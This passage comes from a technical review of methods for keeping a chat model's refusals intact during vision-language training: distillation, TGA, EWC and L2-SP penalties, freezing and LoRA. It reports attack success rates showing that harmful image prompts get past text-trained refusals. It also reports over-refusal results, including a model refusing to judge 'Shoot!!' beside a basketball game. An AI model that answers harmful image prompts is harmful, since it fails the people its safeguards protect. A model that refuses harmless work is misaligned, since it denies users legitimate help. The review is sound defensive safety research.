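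The visual loss came mostly from copying errors. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, the model trained without distillation answered 726 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the main version answered 600. Scores for recognising printed text barely changed, from 137 to 133 out of 150, but scores for extracting particular fields from documents such as receipts and forms fell from 147 to 84 out of 200.

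Irawan and colleagues examined 172 questions that only the model without distillation answered correctly. They found three kinds of error:

- **Correcting:** the model turned nonsense strings into real words, such as "PEAEC" into "peace".
- **Reading the wrong field:** the model gave a shop's opening hours instead of the date on the receipt.
- **Paraphrasing:** the model rounded 5.04 to 5 or shortened a description it should have copied.

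A text model gives high probability to common words and plausible continuations, and the student learns to do the same. The main version didn't use distillation on document data, so this tendency must have spread from the language-heavy data through the shared weights. A developer who uses this method should test separately whether the student copies text exactly, since a wrong total on a receipt can look plausible.

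The evidence is limited to one small model family and a single run for each version. The starting model could already process images, so the main version's text score of 0.444 means it avoided further loss. The paper doesn't give the original text model's score, so we can't tell how much language ability the first round of vision-language training had removed.

The study didn't test refusals, and the method may not protect refusals of harmful pictures. The text model receives the picture through the student's keys and values, so a picture that fails to trigger a refusal in the student may also fail to trigger one in the text model. If training starts from the chat model, both models initially have the same language weights and would give the same predictions. The penalty could then resist later changes, but it couldn't add refusals that the student lacked at the start.

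### Matching hidden states for pictures and captions

A developer can train the model to represent a picture more like a description of it, instead of changing the teacher's input. To test whether this could affect refusals, Xu and colleagues first added the average hidden state of a caption to the hidden states of its picture in various groups of layers. Refusals increased most when they did this in the layers where harmful text begins to make words such as "sorry" more likely.

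Their training method, TGA, applies the idea at every layer. LLaVA-1.5-13B writes a caption for each training picture, and a search system retrieves a related text from a large collection. The model being trained processes the caption by itself, then processes the retrieved text, picture and question together. For each layer, write C, I and R for the average hidden states of the caption, picture and retrieved text. The training code adds this loss to the ordinary cross-entropy:

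−cos(I, C) + log(1 + exp(cos(R, C) − cos(I, C)))

The first term pulls the picture towards its caption. The second is smaller when the picture is closer to the caption than the retrieved text is. The loss Yang and colleagues used during projector training has a similar purpose, but TGA compares representations throughout the language model.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct this way on the ordinary LLaVA data, without any safety examples that used pictures. Its average ASR on their harmful pictures was 78.8%, compared with 99.1% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same chat model. The TGA model avoided harmful descriptions between 9% of the time, for gore, and 31% of the time, for guns. The chat model's ASR on captions was 66.2%, so TGA closed most of the gap between LLaVA-1.6 and the chat model, but only because this chat model was weak on text too.

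Scores on visual tests were close to or above those from the LLaVA-1.5 recipe on the same chat model. They were 71.7% compared with 67.9% on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and 58.7% compared with 58.8% on SEED-Bench, a broader test. Xu and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal.

The retrieved text makes the safety result harder to interpret. The collection contained about 1.15 million ordinary captions and 5,000 harmful texts, and the full method also used retrieved text during testing. The model could therefore receive harmful text along with a harmful picture, making refusal easier. This can't explain the whole result, because retrieved text made little difference to LLaVA-1.5, and without retrieved text TGA was still safer than LLaVA-1.5.

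TGA also doesn't replace an anchor on text, because the captions pass through the model being trained rather than a frozen copy. If training weakens refusals of harmful text, TGA would align pictures with the weakened representations. A developer could combine TGA with a KL penalty on text prompts, or compute the caption states with the frozen chat model.

### A vision-language teacher with extra information

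A frozen vision-language model can process the same picture as the student, but it needs extra information to teach the student anything new, just as the teacher does in Shenfeld and colleagues' method.

In *Vision-OPD*, Yuan, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a crop of the relevant part of the picture and the student the whole picture. The student wrote the responses, and training brought its predictions closer to the teacher's. With 6,200 training examples, Qwen3.5-9B's average score on six tests of fine visual detail rose from 72.7% to 79.1%, which shows that a student can learn from a teacher with a better view of the same picture. But the teacher was a moving average rather than a frozen model, and the researchers didn't test refusals.

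For safety, the extra information can be text. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (Deng, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied pictures and requests that seem harmless separately but may be dangerous together. The teacher was a frozen copy of Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct that also received a written note about the user's possible intent. For the banknote plate, the note might say that the plate shows a banknote design, that the user wants to make prints, and that it's unclear whether the prints are for a museum display or fraud. The student wrote one response without the note, and training minimised forward KL on that response.

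The quality of the notes mattered more than whether the teacher had them. The existing notes often assumed bad intentions that neither the picture nor the question supported. When the researchers gave these notes to the teacher, the share of replies that opened with a refusal rose from 12.9% to 45.0%. With new notes that recorded only visible evidence and open questions, it was 12.1%.

The main measure, joint success, is the share of responses that are helpful and receive the highest safety score. The table shows it before training, after training without notes, and after training with the new notes.

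| Test | Before | No notes | New notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIUO and HoliSafe, risks from combining picture and text | 43.9% | 46.1% | 53.5% |
| BeaverTails-V | 31.0% | 39.3% | 49.0% |
| MSSBench, risks that depend on the situation | 39.0% | 36.5% | 39.0% |
| MOSSBench, harmless prompts that look dangerous | 29.3% | 30.0% | 37.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 30.3% | 26.1% | 34.1% |

Training with notes improved four of the five results. The gain on MOSSBench suggests the model didn't simply refuse more. But joint success doesn't distinguish between harmful answers, needless refusals and other unhelpful replies, so it can't replace an ASR and an over-refusal rate, which Deng and colleagues don't report.

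Training used 1,447 safety examples and 2,500 ordinary dialogues. Visual ability rose slightly overall, from 53.3% to 54.5%, but fell to 46.1% when training left out the ordinary dialogues. These dialogues may also explain some of the changes in the "no notes" column, where the teacher had little to add.

In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used a model's own guided responses as training data for two vision-language models that write out their reasoning before answering. For each harmful prompt, the model reasons with a general safety instruction, revises that reasoning with guidance about the harm, and then writes an answer with separate guidance about what to do. For harmless prompts, the model responds without guidance. Ordinary fine-tuning then trains the model to give these responses without the extra instructions.

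The researchers compared this with training on a stronger model's responses to the same prompts. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average over two sets of attacks, and the over-refusal rate is the average over two sets of harmless prompts.

| Model | Training | ASR | Over-refusal | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | None | 58.1% | 30.7% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-CoT | Stronger model's responses | 2.8% | 71.7% | 61.1% |
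| LLaVA-CoT | Own guided responses | 1.7% | 55.9% | 62.2% |
| R1-OneVision | None | 60.3% | 33.4% | 63.1% |
| R1-OneVision | Stronger model's responses | 1.3% | 69.5% | 58.2% |
| R1-OneVision | Own guided responses | 2.6% | 58.7% | 62.6% |

Guided self-distillation almost eliminated successful attacks and preserved visual ability, but both models then refused more than half of the harmless test prompts. Training on the stronger model's responses made them refuse even more. One model trained this way refused to say whether "Shoot!!" was safe beside a picture of a basketball game. LLaVA-CoT's average score on visual questions barely changed, so that score would not have revealed the extra refusals.

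Most of the safety gain came from the guidance. When LLaVA-CoT trained on its own responses without guidance, the attack success rate fell only to 51.4%. A general safety instruction brought it to 40.5%, guided reasoning to 29.9%, and guidance for the final answer to 1.7%. Training on a frozen vision-language model's responses will therefore preserve its weak refusals of image prompts unless the developer adds information about what is harmful. This method is closer to new safety training than to anchoring, because someone must first identify the harmful prompts and write suitable guidance.

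### How far text refusals carry over to images

Text refusals carry over best when the harmful request is typed. Yousaf and colleagues added the same safety instruction to typed requests and to requests written inside a picture. The attack success rate on LLaVA-CoT fell from 55.6% to 0% for typed requests, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% for requests in pictures. The comparison isn't quite even, because LLaVA-CoT doesn't use its usual reasoning mode without an image, but the difference is large.

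Li and colleagues also paired harmful pictures with ordinary questions. Nine of their ten models refused less than 26% of the time, compared with 10% to 60% when the picture contained a written harmful request. Answering an ordinary question about a harmful picture is not always harmful, so these rates measure how strongly the models react to pictures and words, not how dangerous their answers are.

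The text-only safety training by Chakraborty and colleagues also stopped most of their image attacks, which was more encouraging. But when Xu and colleagues tested that method on harmful pictures, attacks succeeded 86.5% of the time on average. The earlier attacks combined text and images, while the later test depended on recognising harm in the picture itself. The models and judges also differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they show that stopping one kind of image attack doesn't guarantee protection against another.

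Two other studies support the finding by Zhang and colleagues that a direction computed from text can trigger refusals of image prompts. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such a direction made refusal of risky combinations of picture and text more likely, and that in some layers it had a weaker effect on harmless visual questions. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) also reports that text directions work on images and video, but that some features of image input make refusal of harmless prompts more likely too.

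The original chat model therefore has refusals worth transferring, but an anchor on text prompts can't be expected to transfer them to image prompts by itself. The layer freezing by Lee and colleagues also helped mainly on text. For a developer with limited resources, the most practical addition is a set of harmful pictures with accurate captions, using the chat model's refusals of the captioned requests as targets. The set should also include harmless pictures with the same questions, so that the model learns to refuse the question about the banknote plate but still answer it fully for the woodcut. The safety tests should use pictures of both kinds that were not in the training set, because a low ASR on text is weak evidence of how the model will handle pictures.

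## Penalising distance from the original weights

A weight-space penalty limits changes to the weights, so it needs no prompts during training and no teacher model that can interpret images. Its weakness is that two changes of the same size can affect refusals very differently, depending on which weights changed.

### Squared distance from the starting point

The simplest version adds the squared distance between the new and original weights to the task loss:

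L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ is one weight of the model being trained and θᵢ⁰ is its value in the chat model. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) called this penalty L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point", in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. The sum covers only weights that both models have. The chat model has no projector, so a developer would give the projector ordinary weight decay, as Li, Grandvalet and Davoine did with newly added layers.

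Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. Suppose a weight is 0.80 in the chat model and training on images lowers it to 0.78. L2-SP pulls it back up with a gradient of size 0.02λ, while weight decay pulls it further down with a gradient of size 0.78λ. Weight decay also moves weights that training on the images would not have changed, so in full fine-tuning it can't replace a penalty on distance from the original weights.

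Li, Grandvalet and Davoine compared L2-SP, which penalises distance from the original weights, with ordinary weight decay on image classifiers. They trained each classifier on a large dataset, fine-tuned it on a smaller one, then restored its original output layer and tested it on the first task again. Accuracy on that task fell by 14.1 to 24.1 points with weight decay and by only 3.6 to 5.3 points with L2-SP. Accuracy on the new task was also 1.1 to 4.6 points higher with L2-SP. But the smaller datasets had at most 100 training images per class, which favours any method that limits learning, and vision-language training uses far more data.

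Their analysis of the penalty shows where it gives way. Suppose the task loss alone would move the weights to θ*, and its curvature in some direction is h. With the penalty, the weights in that direction end up at

(h θ* + λ θ⁰) / (h + λ)

With λ = 1, the weights move 90% of the way to θ* in directions where h is 9, but only 9% where h is 0.1. L2-SP therefore protects the directions that matter least to the image task. If refusals depend on a direction that also matters a lot to that task, the penalty does little to preserve them.

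### Weighting each parameter by its importance

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, gives each weight its own penalty:

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

The importance Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in that weight:

Fᵢ = average over x of Σ_y p(y|x) · (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²

In a language model, x is the prompt plus the response tokens so far, y is a possible next token, and p is the reference model's probability of y given x. The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. For 7 billion weights, that would be about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so EWC uses only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight.

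Summing over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would take too long, so a developer can estimate the diagonal by sampling:

1. Choose prompts and let the chat model answer them.
2. At a position in the response, sample a next token from the chat model's distribution.
3. Backpropagate the log probability of that token and square the gradient for every weight.
4. Repeat for many positions and prompts, and average the squares.

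Each sample's gradient has to be squared before averaging. Gradients for tokens sampled from the model's own distribution have an expected value of zero, so squaring the mean gradient of 32 independent samples gives, on average, 1/32 of the correct value.

Which weights elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects depends on the prompts used to compute Fisher information. A weight that affects only replies to harmful requests has a gradient near zero on requests for recipes or travel advice. If the developer uses only ordinary conversations like these, EWC will barely penalise changes to that weight. To protect refusals, the developer needs the same mixture of harmful and ordinary prompts as for a KL penalty.

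*Act on What You See* (2026) applies the same principle to a robot model that takes in images and text and outputs movements. The model first learns to move considerately around people, then to slow down or stop before a collision. During the second stage, an EWC penalty protects the first behaviour. Its Fisher information is computed only on camera frames from safe situations, so the weights that matter most in those situations get the strongest protection.

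Even suitable prompts can give misleading importances. Many implementations skip the sampling in step 2 and use the token that appears in the dataset, which gives the "empirical" Fisher information. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, point out that this version almost vanishes when the model is confident and correct. If the dataset's token is "Sorry" and the model gives it probability p, the squared gradient for its logit is (1 − p)². This is 0.01 when p is 0.90 and 0.0001 when p is 0.99, so the firmest refusals would get the least protection.

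Liu and Chang propose reversing the sign of all logits while computing the importances, so that a confident correct answer produces a large gradient. In the three-token example used earlier, this raises the value for "Sorry" from 0.01 to 0.95. The change is a heuristic, and it loses the close relation between Fisher information and KL divergence.

### Why small weight changes and KL are related

Let δ be the change in the weights, g(y) the gradient of log p(y) at the original weights, and H(y) its matrix of second derivatives. For small δ, the trained model's distribution q satisfies

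log q(y) ≈ log p(y) + δ·g(y) + ½ δᵀH(y)δ

Substituting this into the forward KL gives

KL(p‖q) ≈ −δ·Σ p(y)g(y) − ½ δᵀ[Σ p(y)H(y)]δ

The first sum is zero. Since p(y)g(y) is the gradient of p(y), the sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. Differentiating that sum once more shows that Σ p(y)H(y) equals −F, where F is the full Fisher matrix. Therefore

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ ≈ ½ Σᵢ Fᵢ δᵢ²

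The last step drops the off-diagonal entries. Reverse KL has the same approximation. So in theory, EWC with penalty weight λ approximates a KL penalty with the same λ on the prompts used to compute F. Using L2-SP amounts to assuming that every weight has the same Fisher information.

That assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose two weights, a and b, affect the reply to the harmful request in the earlier example, where "Sorry" has a probability of 0.90. Lowering a by 1 lowers the logit of "Sorry" by 2, but lowering b by 1 lowers it by only 0.1. The Fisher information of each weight is the square of its effect on the logit, multiplied by 0.90 × 0.10.

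| | Weight a | Weight b |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the weight | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| L2-SP penalty, λ = 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Fisher information | 0.36 | 0.0009 |
| EWC penalty, λ = 1 | 0.045 | 0.00011 |
| Actual forward KL | 0.059 | 0.00011 |
| New probability of "Sorry" | 0.77 | 0.895 |

L2-SP penalises the two changes equally, though the first weakens the refusal noticeably and the second hardly weakens it at all. EWC penalises the first more, and its penalties are close to the actual KL.

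The approximation gets worse as the change grows, especially for a confident refusal. The next table compares the two values when only the logit of "Sorry" falls.

| Original probability | Fall in logit | New probability | Actual KL | Fisher approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 0.14 | 1.45 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

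In the last row, the approximation is about seven times too low even though it uses the exact Fisher information. The model gives "Sorry" such a high probability that a small change barely affects it, and Fisher information measures only the effect of small changes. The empirical version would give an estimate of 0.00125, nearly 700 times too low.

One advantage of a quadratic penalty such as EWC is that its pull keeps growing with distance, while the pull of a KL penalty on a logit has an upper limit. EWC will therefore always stop the drift caused by steady pressure from the image data eventually, but possibly too late. With λ = 0.1 and a constant gradient of 0.1 against "Sorry", the logit would fall by 11 before the two balanced, and the model would have stopped refusing well before then.

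Dropping the off-diagonal entries can cause a larger error. If 1,000 weights affect the logit of "Sorry" equally and all change by the same amount, their effects add up, and ½ δᵀFδ is 1,000 times the diagonal estimate. Training does move weights together, because the same gradient updates them all. This may be one reason developers end up using very large values of λ for EWC, up to 10⁸ in one study below.

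Fine-tuning experiments suggest that refusals depend on many weights jointly. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) froze the weights that mattered most for safety in a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, then trained the rest on an ordinary text task. Freezing a weight is like giving it an infinite penalty. The average attack success rate over direct requests and three jailbreak methods was 53.8% with nothing frozen, 34.0% with 10% frozen and 18.4% with 50% frozen.

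Kim and colleagues then expressed each weight matrix in coordinates aligned with the directions of the model's hidden states on safety examples. Freezing 10% of the coefficients in these coordinates reduced the ASR to 14.7%, lower than when they froze half of the ordinary weights. Computing EWC's importances in such coordinates might also reduce the diagonal error, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this. Their result is consistent with the finding that fewer than 100 neurons drive refusals in many models, because each neuron has thousands of incoming weights and depends on every earlier layer.

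### Tests on multimodal models

*Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a vision-language model forgot of earlier image tasks as it was trained on one after another. The starting model was either BLIP-2, which had learned to connect images with text but not to follow varied instructions, or InstructBLIP, which had already been trained on many tasks together. EWC penalised moving the weights away from their values at the end of the previous task. The table shows the average score after the last task and the average drop from each earlier task's best score.

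| Method | Score, from BLIP-2 | Drop, from BLIP-2 | Score, from InstructBLIP | Drop, from InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 45.6 | 49.2 | 59.3 | 21.1 |
| EWC | 58.8 | 25.8 | 70.0 | 8.2 |
| Replaying 1% of old data | 80.9 | 4.8 | 72.0 | 7.0 |
| Separate projection layer for each task | 80.7 | 1.7 | 73.0 | 2.7 |

From the weaker starting point, EWC halved the forgetting, but replaying a little old data worked far better. From InstructBLIP, the two methods performed similarly. This is mildly encouraging for EWC, because an aligned chat model, like InstructBLIP, has had broad instruction training. But He and colleagues froze the language model and the image encoder, so the penalty acted only on the module that connects them. Their experiment did not test whether EWC can preserve a chat model's own weights well enough to keep its refusals.

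Liu and Chang tested EWC on ViLT, a small model that processes images and text together but isn't a chat model. They trained it on four tasks in turn, from answering questions about photographs to choosing explanations for a scene, and measured forgetting as the share of a task's original gain in accuracy that later training removed. On NLVR2, which asks whether a statement about two photographs is true, forgetting was 90.7% with ordinary EWC and 27.5% with the version that reverses the logits. Reversing the logits helped less on the other two earlier tasks, where forgetting fell from 72.5% to 50.4% and from 79.4% to 57.5%. The model learned new tasks equally well with both versions, so the better estimate of importance helped, but later training still removed more than half of the gain on two tasks.

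Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a weight penalty with an output penalty on the image encoder CLIP in *TRACER*. They fine-tuned CLIP to classify ImageNet photographs, then tested it on four altered versions of ImageNet, which include sketches and unusually hard photographs. Its average accuracy on these was 59.5% before training, 57.1% after plain fine-tuning, 57.3% with the weight penalty L2-SP, and 59.6% with self-distillation from the frozen original. The gain from L2-SP over plain fine-tuning is within the variation between runs, but the gain from self-distillation is well outside it. Accuracy on ImageNet itself was slightly lower with self-distillation (82.1%) than with L2-SP (82.9%).

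In a smaller experiment, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues taught a digit-recognition model to rely on colour. Its accuracy on the original digits fell by 37.9 points with plain fine-tuning, 13.6 with L2-SP and 1.8 with self-distillation.

They also derived the result of each method for a simplified, linear encoder. If the training data use a direction with strength s, L2-SP keeps a share λ/(s + λ) of the original behaviour in that direction, while self-distillation keeps λ/(1 + λ), regardless of s. With λ = 1 and s = 100, L2-SP keeps about 1% and self-distillation keeps 50%. A larger λ would make L2-SP keep more, but would also block learning in directions that the data use only weakly. This agrees with the earlier analysis of where L2-SP allows the most change. However, the experiments covered only image classification with CLIP-style models, not models that write answers.

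### Weight and output penalties on factual recall

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of penalty tests factual recall in text models. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it couldn't, such as which country a town is in. They tested it on other facts it could recall before training. Accuracy on those facts peaked at about 93% early in training and fell as the model learned the new facts. The table gives the best result for each method.

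| Method | Accuracy on old facts | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay towards zero | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Squared distance from an earlier snapshot | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

The weight penalties kept at most about 5 points more old knowledge than plain fine-tuning, while self-distillation kept about 13 points more. Self-distillation here meant a forward KL penalty towards a frozen snapshot of the model, computed on the training questions and answers. A stronger EWC penalty raised accuracy on old facts to 86.9% but lowered accuracy on new facts to 44.4%.

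Kaplan and colleagues traced the forgetting to similarity between new and old facts. Training on 10,000 invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", lowered accuracy on real places by 10.3 points, compared with 2.1 points when the invented places had random codes for names. With a squared-distance penalty, accuracy still fell by about 10 points. Self-distillation largely prevented the drop, even when the KL covered only the snapshot's 76 most likely tokens at each position, but covering 76 random tokens instead did not. They propose that learning about Bergadena pushes the predictions for similar names towards the wrong country. A KL penalty opposes that push directly, whereas a limit on total weight movement restricts harmful and harmless changes alike.

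The comparison somewhat favours self-distillation. Half of the training data was known facts of the same kinds as the test facts, so the KL penalty acted on closely related predictions. The original pretraining data weren't available, so EWC had to estimate each weight's importance from a sample of known facts. The strength of the squared-distance penalty was matched to self-distillation by gradient size rather than tuned separately. Even so, the gap is large, and poor tuning is unlikely to explain all of it, because the stronger EWC penalty failed.

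The choice of teacher snapshot makes this result harder to apply to vision-language training. The self-distillation teacher had already trained for one pass on known facts, which taught it the short-answer format. When the researchers used the untouched model as the teacher instead, the student learned new facts more slowly and kept fewer old ones than with any other snapshot they tried. They suspect that conflicting answer formats were the cause. A KL penalty on separate text prompts should avoid most of that conflict, because it would not apply to the image data.

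All of these results measure factual recall in text models. The 13-point advantage may not carry over to refusal, which is a general way of responding to many requests rather than a single association like a fact.

### What is known about refusals

One study has tested EWC directly on refusals, again in text models. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) first gave LLaMA2-7B safety training with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless data for three tasks and measured the average attack success rate (ASR) on three sets of harmful requests.

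Besides EWC, they tested two methods that constrain what the model computes. The first penalises changes in the last hidden states on the task data. The second stores the safety-trained model's logits on a few hundred safety examples and penalises changes in those. This is closely similar to a KL penalty on harmful prompts.

| Method | ASR after mathematics | Mathematics accuracy | ASR after programming | Programming accuracy |
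|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Hidden states | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Stored logits | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

After mathematics training, EWC left the model answering nearly half of the harmful requests. The model was much safer after programming training, but it learned less than half as much of the task, so it may have stayed safer partly because it changed less. On the third task, judging film reviews, plain fine-tuning did little damage and every method looked good. Alssum and colleagues report only one EWC result per task. Another λ might have balanced safety and learning better, but the improvement would have to be large to match the results with stored logits.

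Training on the stored logits increased over-refusal. In a version of the mathematics experiment with 10% harmful data, the model trained this way refused 14.4% of harmless but dangerous-looking prompts, compared with 3.0% for the hidden-state method and 1.3% for plain fine-tuning. That test did not include EWC.

A brief literature search found no experiment that applied L2-SP or EWC to a chat model's weights during vision-language training and then measured refusals, though one may exist. The most useful missing comparison would be to train the same chat model on the same image data separately with no penalty, with L2-SP, with EWC and with a KL penalty. Computing EWC's importances once on harmful requests and once on ordinary conversations would show how much the choice of data matters. Until someone runs this comparison, an output penalty on harmful text prompts is the better-supported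 choice. L2-SP takes little extra computation, so it can be added to the output penalty. Averaging the original and trained models' weights after training is another way to stay closer to the original.

### Memory, computation and LoRA

With full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter chat model, L2-SP needs a 14 GB copy of the original model, as a KL penalty does. But L2-SP only subtracts the original weights from the current ones, so it doesn't have to run the copy. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine found that it added less than 1% to the arithmetic in each training step of their image classifier.

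EWC also stores one importance per weight, which takes another 14 GB in 16-bit precision or 28 GB in 32-bit. The importances are computed from squared gradients, which can be small enough for float16 to round to zero (a gradient of 0.00001 has a square of 10⁻¹⁰), so bfloat16 or 32-bit storage is safer. Estimating the importances takes a forward and a backward pass for each sampled example, and is done only once, before training.

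With LoRA, weight decay pulls the model towards its original weights W instead of towards zero, because the new weights are W + BA and the decay shrinks A and B. This isn't the same as L2-SP, which would penalise the change itself, ‖BA‖². If B and A were single numbers, the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) would both change the weight by 1, so L2-SP would penalise them equally. Weight decay would penalise the second pair more, because its sum of squares is 4.25 and the first pair's is 2. The code can compute ‖BA‖² as the trace of (BᵀB)(AAᵀ). With rank 16, both matrices are only 16 × 16, and the calculation can be done without a copy of the original weights.

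*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that such a penalty can have unwanted effects. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for cats, from another model's outputs that seem unrelated to it. LoRA adapters of rank 256 barely acquired the trait from 10,000 examples, but with a tuned penalty on A and B, they acquired it about as strongly as unpenalised adapters of rank 8. The penalty limits how far the weights move from the original, but even a small change can produce an unwanted behaviour.

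Applying EWC to a LoRA adapter's own weights can leave A unprotected. Training normally starts with B at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero too, so Fisher information computed at that point gives every weight in A an importance of zero. The importances should instead come from the full matrix W, and the penalty should apply to the corresponding entries of BA. This requires storing an importance for every entry of W and forming the full product BA during training, which loses much of the memory saving from LoRA.

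## Anchoring compared with freezing and merging

Developers can also protect a chat model without an anchoring term. They can freeze some or all of its weights, add text or safety examples to the training data, repair the model with safety tuning afterwards, or average the weights of two models. Of these methods, only freezing the whole chat model guarantees that its refusals stay the same, and only for prompts without images.

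### Freezing the whole text model

If training changes only the image encoder, the projector, or new layers that do nothing when there is no image, the new model computes exactly the same next-token distributions on text prompts as the chat model. Its text ASR, over-refusal and language scores stay the same as long as the developer doesn't change the system prompt, prompt format or sampling settings. A KL penalty can only make differences from the chat model small, and only on prompts similar to those used to compute the penalty.

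When there is an image, the frozen layers receive vectors that never appeared in safety training. *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization* (Pikabea, Lacunza and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta froze the language model when it added vision to Llama 3. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 Vision refused far fewer harmful prompts when part of the prompt was an image. *ETA* (2024) reports that the 11-billion-parameter version gave unsafe responses to between 7% and 44% of prompts in five tests. Zong and colleagues tested ten vision-language models on harmful image prompts, including InstructBLIP, which also has a frozen text model, and all ten answered them at high rates.

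Freezing the whole language model also limits what a vision-language model can learn about images. *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (Srivastava, Harun and colleagues, 2024) reports that models with a frozen language model perform worse than LLaVA and can't learn a new image task from examples in the prompt. The size of the loss varies. *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes teaching finished vision-language models five skills, including counting and reading clocks. In LLaVA-OneVision, training only the projector raised accuracy on these skills by 2.3 points, compared with 31.8 for training the language model. In Qwen2.5-VL, training the encoder and projector together raised it by 12.1 points, compared with 16.8 for training the language model.

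### Freezing selected layers or matrices

In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, freezing layers 6 to 14 of LLaMA-2 Chat reduced the text ASR but hardly helped with images. The average score on three visual benchmarks was no lower with these layers frozen (65.2%) than with full fine-tuning (64.3%). Freezing layers 15 to 31 instead lowered it to 48.3% without making the model safer. With Vicuna, freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered the visual score by about one point.

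Partial freezing can't guarantee the same text outputs, because the frozen layers receive hidden states from earlier layers that have changed, and later layers can process the frozen layers' outputs differently.

Zhu and colleagues froze particular matrices in every layer instead of whole layers. Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and computes

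W_down · [SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x)]

where x is the token's hidden state, SiLU is a smooth activation function and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The gate and up matrices detect features in x, and the down matrix writes the result back into the hidden state. The table shows the average gain on each new skill just after training on it, and the change on eight other visual benchmarks after all five skills, in percentage points.

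| Weights trained | LLaVA-OneVision, new skills | LLaVA-OneVision, other tests | Qwen2.5-VL, new skills | Qwen2.5-VL, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 | +16.8 | −24.6 |
| Attention matrices only | +24.9 | −0.6 | +16.1 | +0.6 |
| All feed-forward matrices | +31.1 | −15.7 | +17.7 | −10.9 |
| Gate and up matrices only | +30.5 | −2.1 | +16.8 | −4.6 |

Freezing the down matrix kept nearly all of the learning and prevented most of the forgetting. A third model, LLaVA-NeXT, forgot more under every method, but attention-only training reduced its forgetting from 35.9 points to 7.7.

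Much of this forgetting seems to be a shift in what the model tends to write. A model whose feed-forward matrices were retrained on counting began describing pictures with sentences such as "There are 2 photos in the photo". Across methods and training steps, the probability of number words in ordinary captions correlated strongly with forgetting (0.84). Refusals could weaken in the same way if training on image answers makes compliant openings more likely. Attention-only training is therefore worth testing for safety, but Zhu and colleagues didn't measure refusals.

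### LoRA

LoRA leaves the original weights W on disk, but the model runs with W + BA, so LoRA doesn't guarantee preserved behaviour any more than full fine-tuning does. Even a small BA can change behaviour a lot. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on Janus-Pro-7B, a model that answers questions about images and generates images. One adapter changed the weights by only 1.9% but cut the model's perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy, where lower means better prediction) on Welsh text from 40.7 to 9.6.

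A single LoRA run did no clear damage to abilities outside its training data. But training the model on Welsh text and then continuing with the same adapter on generating anime pictures raised its perplexity from 12.2 to 229.8 on ordinary English text and to 4,634 on Welsh. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 47.7% to 47.2%, so testing on MMLU alone would have missed a severe change in how the model writes.

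These runs already had a KL penalty towards the original model, but only on the kind of output being trained, so nothing constrained the text predictions during the picture stage. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth reduced the damage about sevenfold. Adding a KL penalty on text during the picture stage removed the damage to general abilities without reducing what the model learned about pictures. The penalty didn't preserve the Welsh, because its reference was the original model, which had almost no ability in Welsh.

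This is good evidence for keeping a text anchor active while a model trains on images, especially when training has several stages. However, the image stage taught the model to generate images rather than answer questions about them, and Colasurdo and colleagues didn't test refusals.

### Adding text and safety examples

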